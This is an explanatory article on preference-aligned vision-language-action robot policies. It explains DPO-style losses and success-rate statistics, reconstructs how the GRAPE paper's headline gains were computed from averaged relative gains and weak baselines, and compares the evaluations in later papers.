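# Evaluating reported success and safety gains from preference-aligned robot policies

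## What preference-aligned robot policies are and what their papers claim

A preference-aligned robot policy is a neural network that controls a robot and has been fine-tuned on comparisons between better and worse behaviour. The method comes from language models, where developers take two answers to the same question, mark one as better and adjust the model towards it. Since late 2024, several robotics groups have applied it to robot arms, comparing two attempts at a task instead of two answers. They report that the adjusted policies succeed more often, handle new tasks better and have fewer collisions. The reliability of these results depends on what the fine-tuning changes and how the groups calculated their percentages.

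### What the policy does at each step

Most of this work starts from a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Developers take a vision-language model already trained on images and text from the web and train it further to produce motor commands. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace the term VLA to RT-2, a 2023 system, and report that most of the recent models have 3 to 7 billion parameters.

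The policy runs in a loop. At each time step it receives the current image, the instruction ("put the carrot on the plate") and often the positions of the robot's joints. It outputs an action, the arm carries it out, and the camera supplies the next image. In *OpenVLA* (2024), an open model that many later experiments build on, an action is a short list of numbers for moving, turning and closing the gripper. Each number falls into one of 256 bins, and the network picks a bin much as a language model picks its next word. It therefore assigns a probability to every possible action, and preference training works on those probabilities. Many newer policies plan a whole chunk of actions at once. The chess-playing arm in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) plans 50 joint positions at 15 per second and executes ten of them before it takes a new image.

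A trial, also called a "rollout" or "episode" in papers, is one attempt at one task from one starting state. A trajectory is the record of a trial's images and actions.

### Why imitation leaves failures unused

The usual way to adapt a VLA policy to a particular robot is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A person steers the robot through the task some dozens or hundreds of times, and training then raises the probability that the policy gives to each action the person took. For one demonstration of $T$ steps, training minimises

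$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, q)$$

Here $o_t$ is the image at step $t$, $q$ is the instruction, $a_t$ is the demonstrated action, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the policy with parameters $\theta$ assigns to that action.

Every term in the sum trains the policy to do more of what was demonstrated. Failed attempts in the training data would teach the policy to repeat them, so engineers normally discard them, along with anything they could have shown about what to avoid. Imitation also reproduces flaws in good demonstrations. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, trained an imitation method called Diffusion Policy on recordings that began with a pause, typically about three seconds, before the operator moved. The trained arm hardly ever started moving. Cutting the pause from the same recordings fixed the problem.

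Small errors also compound. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) explains that a slight deviation carries the arm into a state the demonstrations do not cover, where its next action is likely to be even worse. In theory, the total shortfall can grow with the square of the task's length.

Preference alignment is one of several ways to learn from failures. RECAP, the method in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025), uses reward feedback on the robot's own trials together with human corrections. Preference alignment requires less information, only which of two attempts was better.

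### A preference pair and its loss

Suppose a robot arm makes two attempts, from the same starting position, to put a carrot on a plate with a cup nearby. In one, it lifts the carrot over the cup and sets it on the plate. In the other, it swings the carrot sideways and knocks the cup over, but still gets the carrot onto the plate. Both attempts would pass a check for task success. A preference pair consists of the two trajectories and a label marking the one that left the cup standing as better. Someone who cared only about speed might label the same pair the other way round, so the choice of label determines what the policy learns to favour. The label can come from a person or a program. *SmoothVLA* (2026) generates its preferences automatically because human judgements of robot trajectories are expensive to collect.

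The usual training objective is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised for language models. Summed over the steps of a robot trajectory, as in Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, the preference loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T_w}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^w\mid o_t^w,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^w\mid o_t^w,q)} \;-\; \beta\sum_{t=1}^{T_l}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l\mid o_t^l,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l\mid o_t^l,q)}\right)\right]$$

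- The letters $w$ and $l$ mark the winning (preferred) and losing (rejected) attempts, which last $T_w$ and $T_l$ steps.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the reference policy, is a frozen copy from before preference training, normally the SFT policy.
- Each logarithm is positive if the new policy finds the action more probable than the reference policy did, and negative if it finds it less probable.
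- $\beta$ is a positive number that the engineers choose. A larger value keeps the new policy closer to the reference.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the pairs.

Before training, the two policies are identical, so every logarithm is zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training brings the sum for the careful attempt to 2 and the sum for the clumsy one to −3, the difference is 5, the expression inside $\sigma$ is 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.47. Sums of −1 and −6 would give the same loss, because the loss depends only on the difference. The loss can therefore fall while the policy becomes less likely to perform either attempt, so a falling preference loss is poor evidence that the robot has improved.

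The loss needs no model of the physics. *Preference Goal Tuning* (2024) explains that how the cup topples, given the arm's movement, does not depend on which policy chose the movement, so those probabilities cancel out of the ratio. The loss's weakness is that one label covers a whole attempt. *RoDiF* (2026) states the assumption this requires, that each action in the preferred trajectory is likely better than its counterpart in the rejected one. In the carrot example, this is doubtful for most steps. The clumsy attempt may have had the cleaner grasp, and the loss would then make that grasp less likely, along with the swing that hit the cup. Such mistakes may average out over many varied pairs, but there is less reason to expect this with a few dozen.

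*Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) uses a variant called SimPO, a preference loss with no reference policy, to save memory. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) also discusses KTO, a variant that learns from a good-or-bad label on each output instead of from pairs.

None of these objectives guarantees a better robot. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA on a pick-and-place task with DPO and with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which the policy learns from rewards as it practises. PPO did better, and DPO struggled to learn much. They suspect DPO struggled because their sparse rewards made attempts hard to rank, and because the recorded attempts differed too much from the situations the policy met when it acted for itself. They tested only one kind of task, with two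 random seeds per method, so the result doesn't show how well preference alignment works in general.

### The numbers in the headlines

A success rate is the share of trials that meet the task's stated success condition, so 7 successes in 10 trials is a rate of 70%. In one simple case, Cowling counted a trial as a success if a green ball was in the basket within 30 seconds, and as a failure if the gripper was still holding the ball when time ran out.

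Running the robot is slow, but quicker measures can be badly misleading. Kripner and Straka trained policies on five different amounts of data and compared their predicted actions with demonstrated ones. At one point in training, the average error was 22 to 24 millimetres for all five, while their success rates ranged from 8% to 48%.

If success rises from 28% to 43%, the absolute gain is 15 percentage points and the relative gain is 54%, since 15 is 54% of 28. A paper can correctly report either figure with a percent sign. The same absolute gain is a larger relative gain when the comparison policy is weaker. Adding 15 points to a success rate of 80% would be a relative gain of only 19%. A policy that goes from 4% to 8% has doubled its success but still fails 92% of the time.

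A confidence interval shows how much a measured success rate could be due to chance. A 95% interval is computed so that, over many repeated experiments, it contains the true rate 95% of the time. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists intervals of 40% to 89% for 7 successes in 10 trials and 17% to 69% for 4 in 10. Going from 4 to 7 successes is a 75% relative gain, but the two policies could still be equally good. More trials narrow the interval. Near a 50% success rate, *RoboLab* (2026) gives a margin of about 30 percentage points either way for 10 trials and 10 points for 100.

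Luck in training also affects scores. A training seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the training examples. Changing it produces a different policy from the same recipe. In *HIVE-Bench* (2026), three seeds of one recipe scored 28.2%, 32.3% and 29.1% on a set of simulated kitchen tasks. Comparing the lowest score with the highest would show a 14% relative gain with no change of method. Scores also vary when the same trained policy is retested. When Cowling tested one policy twice on ten object placements, the counts differed by 2 successes on average.

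### Four claims and what each one needs

Papers on preference alignment make four kinds of claim, and some make all four: higher success on trained tasks (those that resemble the training data), higher success on unseen tasks (those reportedly absent from it), fewer collisions, and fewer steps to finish the job. Evidence for one claim does little to support the others, since a policy can learn to put a carrot on a plate more often while knocking over more cups on the way.

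Each paper shows a difference between two policies and attributes it to preference alignment. That attribution holds only if there were enough trials, the comparison policy was a fair baseline, the test tasks were not used in training where the claim requires that, and the metric measures what it is named for.

Small experiments often use too few trials. According to *Physical AI* (2026), distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy under conventional statistical standards. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) quotes a warning that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise". Running more trials does not make up for using a single training seed, because even a thousand trials of one trained policy would measure its success rate precisely without showing whether the training recipe would work again.

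A large and statistically solid difference can still mislead if the comparison policy is the wrong one. Preference training usually starts from a finished SFT policy and adds new trials, more training updates and often a new schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Any of these could improve the policy without the preferences. Kripner and Straka started with a policy that succeeded in 29% of 1,000 simulated trials. After a little more training on the same demonstrations, it reached 60% when they lowered the learning rate to zero during that training, and 49% when they kept the rate constant for the same number of updates. A preference-alignment paper that compared its final policy only with its starting point could credit a gain of that kind to the preferences.

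The remedy is a matched-data baseline, which is a comparison policy trained with the same extra trials and compute but without the preference objective. Kripner and Straka also trained policies on the robot's own attempts, in some variants with the failures included and labelled. None of these policies beat, by more than the noise, a policy trained on the demonstrations alone for the same number of updates. This shows that extra experience, even with failures included, does not necessarily improve a policy. It does not refute preference alignment, because they studied one chess task with one training run per setting and did not test a preference loss.

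The preference stage is a second way for test tasks to leak into training, which matters for claims about unseen tasks. A task missing from the human demonstrations may still appear in the trials that engineers later collect and rank. Liu and colleagues kept training and test conditions separate by design, training with 16 objects and 16 table surfaces and testing with nine new objects, 16 new receptacles and five new table surroundings. The number of new items matters more here than the number of trials, as *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out for unseen objects. A hundred attempts at one new can are evidence about that can, not about new objects in general.

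Collision rates and step counts can both mislead. In Cowling's tests, one VLA policy, SmolVLA, never started moving in 47% of trials, all of which would count as safe if measured by collision rate. If failed trials run until a time limit, a higher success rate lowers the average step count even when the arm moves no faster. For example, if the limit is 100 steps and successful trials take 60, going from 3 successes in 10 trials to 5 lowers the average from 88 steps to 80, which would appear as a 9% improvement in efficiency.

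## How a headline gain is computed: the GRAPE paper

GRAPE is an early and much-cited attempt to apply preference alignment to a general-purpose robot policy. Zhang and colleagues released the paper in November 2024 and revised it in February 2025. In the abstract, they report that GRAPE increased success rates by 51.79% on in-domain tasks and by 58.20% on unseen ones. Both figures are averages of relative gains. In percentage points, success on in-domain tasks rose by 15 in simulation and 22.5 on a real robot, and success on unseen tasks rose by about 13 and 17, respectively.

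### How GRAPE makes and ranks its attempts

GRAPE first applies supervised fine-tuning to OpenVLA, an open robot policy with 7 billion parameters. For the real robot, the team recorded 320 demonstrations: 220 of picking up and placing objects such as bananas and milk, 50 of pressing buttons and 50 of knocking things over. For the simulated benchmark SIMPLER, they used 100 demonstrations generated by Octo, another open robot policy. For LIBERO, a second simulated benchmark, they used models that OpenVLA's developers had already fine-tuned.

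The SFT policy then attempts each task five times, and software ranks the attempts. In the real-robot experiments, the vision-language model Hamster splits the task into stages, such as grasping a grape, moving it to a bowl and dropping it. Image-segmentation tools locate the important points in the scene, and GPT-4o writes a short program for each stage that computes a cost from those points. For the stage that moves the grape, one program returns the distance between the gripper and the centre of the bowl. Other programs penalise long paths or passing too close to obstacles. Engineers can adjust thresholds on these costs to make the ranking favour speed or safety.

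The final score of an attempt $\zeta$ combines three parts, with the weights that Zhang and colleagues published:

$$\text{score}=0.01\,P+0.01\,C+2\,S$$

$P$ is the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to its own sequence of actions. $C$ is the score from the cost programs. $S$ is 1 if the attempt completed the task and 0 if it did not. Suppose one attempt succeeds with a log-probability of −150 and another fails with −100. Leaving the cost programs aside, the success scores 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and the failure scores −1. The failure would score higher only if its log-probability exceeded that of the success by more than 200.

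If GRAPE ranked attempts by success alone, it would often have no successful attempt to prefer. At a 28% success rate, roughly that of the SFT policy in SIMPLER, five independent attempts would all fail about 19% of the time. GRAPE would then use the costs and the policy's own probabilities to choose the least bad failure as its preferred example.

For each task, GRAPE labels the highest-scoring attempt as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected, then trains on these pairs with the trajectory-level loss given earlier. The preference data are very small. On the real robot, the team ran 15 tasks five times each and kept 30 of the 75 trajectories, which is consistent with one best and one worst attempt per task, or 15 pairs. The preference sets for SIMPLER and LIBERO came from 80 and 20 trajectories, respectively.

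The procedure can repeat, with the updated policy making new attempts for the next round. In SIMPLER, in-domain success reached 43% after one round, 45% after two and 45.5% after three. Zhang and colleagues used the first-round figure for the headline gain rather than their best result.

### The tests and their scores

SIMPLER is a set of simulated scenes built to resemble real robot set-ups. Zhang and colleagues used four of its tasks as in-domain tests: putting a carrot on a plate, an eggplant in a basket and a spoon on a towel, and stacking one cube on another. They also made 15 variants that they call unseen. Three have new objects (soft-drink cans), eight change the size or shape of the carrot or spoon, and four have instructions reworded by GPT-4o. Every task score is a multiple of 2%, which is consistent with 50 trials per task.

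LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks each. One varies the layout, one the objects and one the goal, and the fourth contains longer tasks. Zhang and colleagues describe all their LIBERO tests as in-domain.

The real robot was a Franka arm with a longer gripper, because the standard one was too short for some tasks. Every policy attempted each of 30 tasks ten times, from the same starting positions. Four tasks were in-domain. The other 26 tested how the policies handled changed backgrounds and distracting objects, new objects, different actions, reworded instructions, and "language grounding", which here means telling left from right. The label "unseen" overstates how new some tasks were, since the demonstrations already included button presses and knock-downs.

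The table compares the SFT version of OpenVLA with GRAPE, using success rates as the charts in the second version round them.

| Setting | Tasks | SFT | GRAPE | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | In-domain | 28.0% | 43.0% | 15.0 | 53.6% |
| SIMPLER | New objects | 32.7% | 40.7% | 8.0 | 24.5% |
| SIMPLER | New sizes and shapes | 29.5% | 41.8% | 12.3 | 41.7% |
| SIMPLER | Reworded instructions | 28.0% | 47.0% | 19.0 | 67.9% |
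| LIBERO | In-domain | 74.7% | 80.2% | 5.5 | 7.4% |
| Franka arm | In-domain | 45.0% | 67.5% | 22.5 | 50.0% |
| Franka arm | Visual changes | 35.0% | 55.0% | 20.0 | 57.1% |
| Franka arm | New objects | 25.0% | 52.5% | 27.5 | 110.0% |
| Franka arm | Different actions | 24.3% | 35.7% | 11.4 | 46.9% |
| Franka arm | Reworded instructions | 45.0% | 50.0% | 5.0 | 11.1% |
| Franka arm | Language grounding | 20.0% | 46.7% | 26.7 | 133.5% |

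The improvement is broad. GRAPE beat the SFT policy on 17 of the 19 SIMPLER tasks. On the Franka arm it did better on 24 of 30 tasks, tied on three and did worse on three. With only ten trials per task, the individual counts are unreliable, but a pattern this consistent is hard to dismiss. Part of the gain came from better grasping. On the arm, the share of trials with a successful grasp rose from 48% to 63%. The policy also dropped or misplaced fewer objects afterwards, or missed fewer final steps: 80% of its grasps led to a completed task, up from 67%. (For buttons and knock-downs, a "grasp" means reaching and manipulating the target correctly.)

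Category averages can hide large differences between objects. In the SIMPLER tests with new sizes and shapes, the SFT policy averaged 29.5% on the four carrot tasks and the same on the four spoon tasks. GRAPE raised the carrot average to 49% but the spoon average only to 34.5%.

### Rebuilding the in-domain headline

The abstract's 51.79% is the average of the relative gains on the in-domain tasks in SIMPLER and on the Franka arm:

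$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{43-28}{28}+\frac{67.5-45}{45}\right)=\frac{53.57\%+50.00\%}{2}=51.79\%$$

The digits after the decimal point in the headline gain are meaningless because the gain was computed from rounded averages. The SFT policy scored 30%, 32%, 20% and 28% on the four SIMPLER tasks, an average of 27.5%, and GRAPE averaged 42.5%. Zhang and colleagues rounded these averages to 28% and 43% before computing the gain. Without that rounding, the headline would be 52.27%. The half-point difference hardly matters for judging the method.

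Leaving out LIBERO has a larger effect. All of its tasks were in-domain, but the average excludes its relative gain of 7.4%. Including LIBERO as a third setting of equal weight would lower the in-domain figure from 51.79% to 37.0%. The omission may be innocent, since only SIMPLER and the Franka tests have both in-domain and unseen tasks. Still, a reader of the abstract would not know that the average leaves out the method's smallest in-domain gain.

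Even the LIBERO gain depends on a rather low baseline. Zhang and colleagues measured OpenVLA at 74.7%, but *What Transfers from Judging Grasps?* (2026) lists it at 76.5% on the same four suites. From the higher baseline, GRAPE's 80.2% is an improvement of 3.7 points, or 4.8% in relative terms. Comparing scores across papers is risky because test set-ups differ, but the 1.8-point difference between the two baselines is about a third of the reported 5.5-point gain.

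### Rebuilding the unseen-task headline

The 58.20% takes one more layer of averaging. First comes the mean of the relative gains in the three unseen SIMPLER categories:

$$\frac{24.5\%+41.7\%+67.9\%}{3}=44.7\%$$

The same calculation for the five unseen categories on the Franka arm gives

$$\frac{57.1\%+110.0\%+46.9\%+11.1\%+133.5\%}{5}=71.7\%$$

The average of 44.7% and 71.7% is 58.2%. Without rounding the intermediate steps, the chart figures give 58.20%, exactly the figure in the abstract. Unrounded task scores give 58.18%. The match with the abstract makes it very likely that Zhang and colleagues used this calculation.

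On the Franka arm, the SFT policy succeeded in 79 of 260 unseen-task trials and GRAPE in 124 of 260. The success rate therefore rose from 30.4% to 47.7%, a gain of 17.3 percentage points, or 57.0% in relative terms. Across the 15 unseen SIMPLER tasks, average success rose from 29.7% to 42.9%, a gain of 13.2 points, or 44.4% in relative terms. Averaging the two relative gains with equal weight gives 50.7%, compared with the headline figure of 58.20%.

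Measured in percentage points, GRAPE's average gain across SIMPLER and the Franka arm was larger on in-domain tasks (18.8 points) than on unseen tasks (15.3). The headline figures of 51.79% for in-domain tasks and 58.20% for unseen tasks are misleading because they make the gain on unseen tasks look larger. On the real robot, GRAPE did better on unseen tasks than the SFT policy, but the gap between in-domain and unseen performance widened from 14.6 points to 19.8.

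### Why weak baselines produce large percentages

The Franka results show how much a weak baseline inflates a relative gain. Success rose by similar amounts on in-domain tasks (22.5 points) and language grounding (26.7 points), but the relative gains are 50% and 133.5% because the SFT policy started at 45% on in-domain tasks and 20% on language grounding.

A strong baseline also limits the relative gain. A policy cannot succeed more than 100% of the time, so the largest possible relative gain over a baseline with success rate $p_0$ is $(1-p_0)/p_0$. This limit is 400% for a 20% baseline but only 34% for LIBERO's 74.7% baseline, so even a perfect policy could not have produced a 51.79% gain on LIBERO.

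GRAPE's relative gain in success rate is about seven times as large on SIMPLER's in-domain tasks as on LIBERO, but its relative reduction in failures is nearly the same on both. The failure rate fell from 72% to 57% on the SIMPLER tasks, a 21% reduction, and from 25.3% to 19.8% on LIBERO, a 22% reduction.

Averaging relative gains also distorts the headline figure, because a category with a weak baseline can dominate the mean. In the language-grounding category, which had three tasks and 30 trials per policy, the SFT policy succeeded 6 times and GRAPE 14 times. Five of the eight extra successes came from a single task, pressing the right-hand button. Each of the five Franka categories has a tenth of the weight in the unseen-task headline, so language grounding contributes 13.4 points of the 58.20%. The visual-change category contributes 5.7 points, although it had 80 trials per policy and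 GRAPE succeeded 16 more times than the SFT policy.

Removing language grounding would lower the headline gain to 50.5%. If the SFT policy had, by chance, succeeded in 8 of the 30 language-grounding trials instead of 6, the relative gain there would have been 75%, and the headline gain would have been about 52%.

Pooling the trials avoids most of this. If category $i$ has relative gain $r_i$, and the baseline had $s_i$ successes in it, the pooled relative gain is

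$$r_{\text{pooled}}=\frac{\sum_i s_i r_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

as long as both policies had the same number of trials in each category. A category where the baseline rarely succeeded therefore gets little weight. On the Franka arm, pooling lowers the unseen-task gain from 71.7% to 57.0%. In SIMPLER it makes almost no difference, because the SFT policy's success rate was close to 30% in all three categories.

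An average across categories can still be reasonable. Pooling gives the most weight to the category with the most trials, and someone who cares equally about new objects and new instructions might want to weight them equally. Averaging each policy's success rates across categories before dividing would do this without letting the category with the weakest baseline dominate the result.

### What changed between the two versions

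Zhang and colleagues reported different gains from the same SIMPLER scores in the first and second versions of the GRAPE paper. In both versions, fine-tuned Octo averaged 18.63%, fine-tuned OpenVLA 29.54% and GRAPE 43.11%. The first version says GRAPE outperformed Octo by 24.48% and OpenVLA by 13.57%, which are differences in percentage points. The second gives relative gains of 131.72% and 46.10%, computed from the averages rounded to one decimal place.

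The team also extended the real-robot tests from 28 tasks to 30, and so from 280 trials per policy to 300. The two new tasks involved folding towels. The SFT policy succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts and GRAPE in 5 of 20. There is nothing wrong with adding harder tests, but these lowered success rates in the action category from 30% to 24.3% for SFT and from 40% to 35.7% for GRAPE, while raising the relative gain from 33% to 47%. Without the towel tasks, the headline gain on unseen tasks would have been 56.8% by the same calculation.

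The overall real-robot averages also changed between the first and second versions, from 33.3% to 32.3% for SFT and from 52.3% to 50.3% for GRAPE. The towels explain only part of this. The first version's figures match an average of seven category averages, while the second version's match the success rate over all trials pooled together. The overall gain is 19 points in the first version and 18 in the second.

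Even within the second version, "improvement" has more than one meaning. In the abstract and the simulation results, it is a relative gain. In the real-robot results, Zhang and colleagues call a rise from 50% to 67.5% a "17.5% improvement", which is a difference in percentage points; the relative gain is 35%. They also report an "average improvement of 33.14%" across SIMPLER and LIBERO over a policy trained with ordinary step-by-step DPO, a comparison added in the revision. The relative gains over that policy are 27.9% in SIMPLER and 5.2% in LIBERO. Their sum is 33.14%, so the average should have been 16.6%.

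The published form is a 2025 paper at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, where Zhang and colleagues kept both success headlines unchanged.

Relative gains are legitimate when they are labelled. Going from 45 to 67.5 successes per 100 attempts is a 50% increase in output, which is useful to know for someone paying for finished work. Someone who has to deal with the failures also needs to know that about a third of the attempts still fail. Giving the success rates before and after training would serve both readers. On in-domain tasks, GRAPE raised success from 28% to 43% in SIMPLER, from 74.7% to 80.2% in LIBERO and from 45% to 67.5% on the Franka arm.

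## What later preference-alignment papers measured

Teams that published after GRAPE ran many more simulated trials, and two of them compared preference training with other ways of using the same extra data. Their statistical reporting improved much less. The main gains in five papers from 2025 and 2026 range from about 1 to 24 percentage points, but none of the papers reports a confidence interval, a significance test or the spread between repeated training runs. Only two of the papers include tests on a real robot.

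### Cheaper sources of preferences

To rank attempts, GRAPE needed fresh trials of every task and cost programs written by a language model. Most later methods use cheaper signals.

*Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025; also circulated as *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization*) introduces HAPO, a method in which a person watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong. HAPO marks the ten actions before each takeover as undesirable and the rest as desirable. It needs no matched pairs, which are hard to collect because nobody can return a real scene to the exact moment before a mistake. Its training loss, a variant of KTO, gives extra weight to good actions that the policy predicts badly and to bad actions that it is close to repeating.

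VISTA, the method in *Enhancing Visual Conditioning via Track-Following Preference Optimization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Chen, Jian and colleagues, 2026), needs no new trials. It draws the coming movement onto the camera image as lines, called tracks. The demonstrated actions, which match the tracks, count as preferred, and actions taken from an unrelated example count as rejected. Training then returns to ordinary imitation without tracks, with an extra term that keeps the policy's internal features close to those of the track-trained network.

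*SmoothVLA* rewards smooth movement. A failed attempt gets a reward of zero, and a successful one gets 1 minus 0.2 times its average jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). At the reported jerk of around 0.4, a success gets about 0.92, so smoothness matters mainly when comparing successful attempts.

*CrossVLA* (Liu, 2026) builds about 200 pairs per task suite from the SFT policy's own trials, with varying amounts of noise in the actions. *DEFLECT* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ranks the actions a policy predicts from a newer camera image above those it predicts from an older one.

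Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *NORA-1.5*, score candidate actions with a world model, a network that predicts what the camera will see after the robot acts. An action scores higher if the predicted view is closer to the goal and, at half the weight, if the action is close to the demonstrated one. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that the world model learned from limited data and is noisy, and that the second criterion can penalise a good alternative route. NORA-1.5 also adds a new action-generating network to an older policy. That change alone improved results considerably, so the total improvement over the older policy is little evidence of how much the preferences helped.

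Other work applies human preferences to diffusion policies, which generate actions by removing noise from random numbers in several steps. *FDPP* (2025) leaves real-world experiments on longer tasks to future work. The abstract of *RoDiF* reports strong performance even when 30% of the preference labels are corrupted.

### Preference training without action probabilities

OpenVLA directly outputs the action probabilities that DPO needs. Many newer policies instead use flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which the network learns the direction from random noise to a good action chunk. Calculating the exact probability of a chunk under such a policy takes a lot of computation.

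*CrossVLA*, *NORA-1.5* and *DEFLECT* all use the network's prediction error as a substitute. A chunk with a lower error counts as more probable. Leaving aside differences in scaling, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[(e_\theta(A^l)-e_{\text{ref}}(A^l))-(e_\theta(A^w)-e_{\text{ref}}(A^w))\big]\Big)$$

Here $A^w$ and $A^l$ are the preferred and rejected chunks, and $e_\theta$ and $e_{\text{ref}}$ are the squared prediction errors of the policy being trained and the frozen reference policy.

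As with ordinary DPO, a falling loss does not mean that the policy has improved. When Zhu and colleagues removed the imitation term that normally accompanies their preference loss, average success on one benchmark fell from 86.8% before preference training to 15.1% after it.

### The five evaluations side by side

The table covers the five papers whose evaluations are described in most detail. RoboMimic, CALVIN and Kinetix are simulated benchmarks, and LIBERO-Plus is LIBERO with changes such as new lighting or reworded instructions. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous actions. GR00T N1.7, SmolVLA and π0.5 are newer VLA policies.

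| Paper | Starting policy | Preferred behaviour | Simulated trials per policy | Real trials per policy | Training seeds | Compared with | Main gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues (HAPO) | OpenVLA | Actions not followed by a human takeover | RoboMimic: 50 per task | 20 in each of 4 conditions | Not stated | Starting policy, two imitation methods, three preference losses | 7.5 |
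| Chen and colleagues (VISTA) | OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT | Actions that match drawn tracks | LIBERO: 50 per task; CALVIN: 1,000 sequences | None | Not stated | SFT and other published policies | 3.1 on LIBERO |
| *SmoothVLA* | OpenVLA | Success with little jerk | LIBERO, LIBERO-Plus: number not stated | None | Ablation run 5 times, no spread given | SFT, and DPO and GRPO without the jerk term | 24.2 over SFT on LIBERO-Plus |
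| Liu (CrossVLA) | OpenVLA | Better of two noisy action chunks | LIBERO: 15 per task, 5 for the baseline | None | 1 | SFT and another fine-tuning adapter | 10.4 |
| Liu (CrossVLA) | π0.5 | Same | LIBERO: 5 per task | None | 1 | Published SFT scores | 1.15 |
| Zhu and colleagues (DEFLECT) | GR00T N1.7, SmolVLA, π0.5, a small Kinetix policy | Actions predicted from a newer image | LIBERO: 50 per task and delay; Kinetix: 1,024 per task and delay | 30 per task on 3 tasks | Not stated | SFT, more SFT, imitation of preferred actions, altered labels | 22.7 at the longest delay |

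The gains are not comparable because they come from different tests, and two of the largest were measured under conditions in which the starting policy performed badly.

### HAPO and its rival training objectives

Xia and colleagues tested whether the human corrections would have helped without a preference loss. On four RoboMimic tasks, the starting policy averaged 40.5% success. Dagger, which imitates demonstrations and the new trials together, scored 39.0%, and Sirius, which gives extra weight to the human corrections, scored 39.5%. HAPO, which uses a preference loss, scored 48.0%, so the extra data alone does not explain its gain.

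The choice of preference loss also affected the results. DPO, with artificially disturbed actions as the rejected examples, scored 37.0%, below the starting policy. KTO without HAPO's reweighting scored 43.5%. A trajectory-level loss taken from GRAPE scored 41.5%, one point above the starting policy, whereas Zhang and colleagues reported a 15-point gain on their in-domain SIMPLER tasks. Xia and colleagues chose the examples by the timing of human takeovers and did not use GRAPE's cost programs, so this was not a replication of GRAPE. Still, it suggests that GRAPE's loss does not reliably produce large gains with other data. On another policy, π0-FAST, the same loss lowered success from 68% to 48% on one task and from 64% to 52% on another.

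HAPO's 7.5-point gain over its starting policy in simulation could be due to chance. Xia and colleagues describe "50 trials under three unseen seeds" for each task, which could mean 50 trials or 150. Fifty is much more likely, because all 28 task scores in their main comparison are even percentages. Fifty trials always give an even percentage, while 150 would give odd ones about half the time. With 50 trials per task, HAPO succeeded in 96 of 200 trials and the starting policy in 81, and a simple 95% interval for the gain runs from about −2 to 17 points.

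The real-robot evidence is stronger. The robot had to fit a square part onto a peg. HAPO raised success from 65% to 85% in the original set-up, from 25% to 55% with a new peg position, from 10% to 30% with a new tablecloth and from 25% to 55% with a new peg colour. Across the four conditions, successes rose from 25 to 45 in 80 trials, a gain of 25 points (95% interval about 10 to 40). Dagger had 22 successes and the GRAPE-style loss had 36. These results all come from one task, and HAPO's nine-success lead over the GRAPE-style loss could be due to chance.

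### Two simulation-only gains

VISTA raised average success on LIBERO from 76.3% to 79.4%. The gain is small, but Chen and colleagues ran 2,000 trials per policy, which was enough to detect it. If the trials are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the gain is about 0.6 to 5.7 percentage points.

Part of the gain may come from a weakened baseline. Chen and colleagues trained OpenVLA to predict eight actions at a time, which lowered its score on LIBERO's spatial suite from 84.7% to 79.6%. VISTA raised it to 84.8%. That is 0.1 points higher than the original one-action OpenVLA on that suite, and VISTA's average across all four suites was 2.9 points higher than the original's.

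In CALVIN, the robot attempts five tasks in a row. With VISTA, OpenVLA's average rose from 3.31 to 3.34 completed tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. OpenVLA-OFT's average rose from 3.87 to 4.02, which is just large enough to distinguish from trial-to-trial noise.

Chen and colleagues also tested simpler ways to use the tracks on the spatial suite. Imitation on a mixture of images with and without tracks did worst, preference training followed by plain SFT did better, and full VISTA did best. These results support the idea that the preference stage helps, although the extra imitation term at the end also contributed.

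*SmoothVLA* does not report the number of trials, so its results are harder to assess. On LIBERO-Plus, average success was 22.0% for SFT and 46.2% for the best SmoothVLA policy. Most of that 24.2-point gain was achieved without the jerk term, which targets smoothness. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares a group of attempts at the same task, and ordinary DPO both reached 39.2% without it. Adding the term raised GRPO by another 7.0 points and DPO by 5.6.

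*SmoothVLA* describes these tests as covering four LIBERO suites, but they may have covered only the spatial suite. The GRPO scores with and without the jerk term are identical to those in an ablation on that suite alone.

The smoothness claims are also slightly inconsistent. The paper reports that SmoothVLA reduced jerk by 4.5% compared with SFT and 13.8% compared with standard reinforcement learning. Average jerk was 0.374 for SFT and 0.402 for standard reinforcement learning, so the percentages imply two different values for the same SmoothVLA policy, 0.357 and 0.347.

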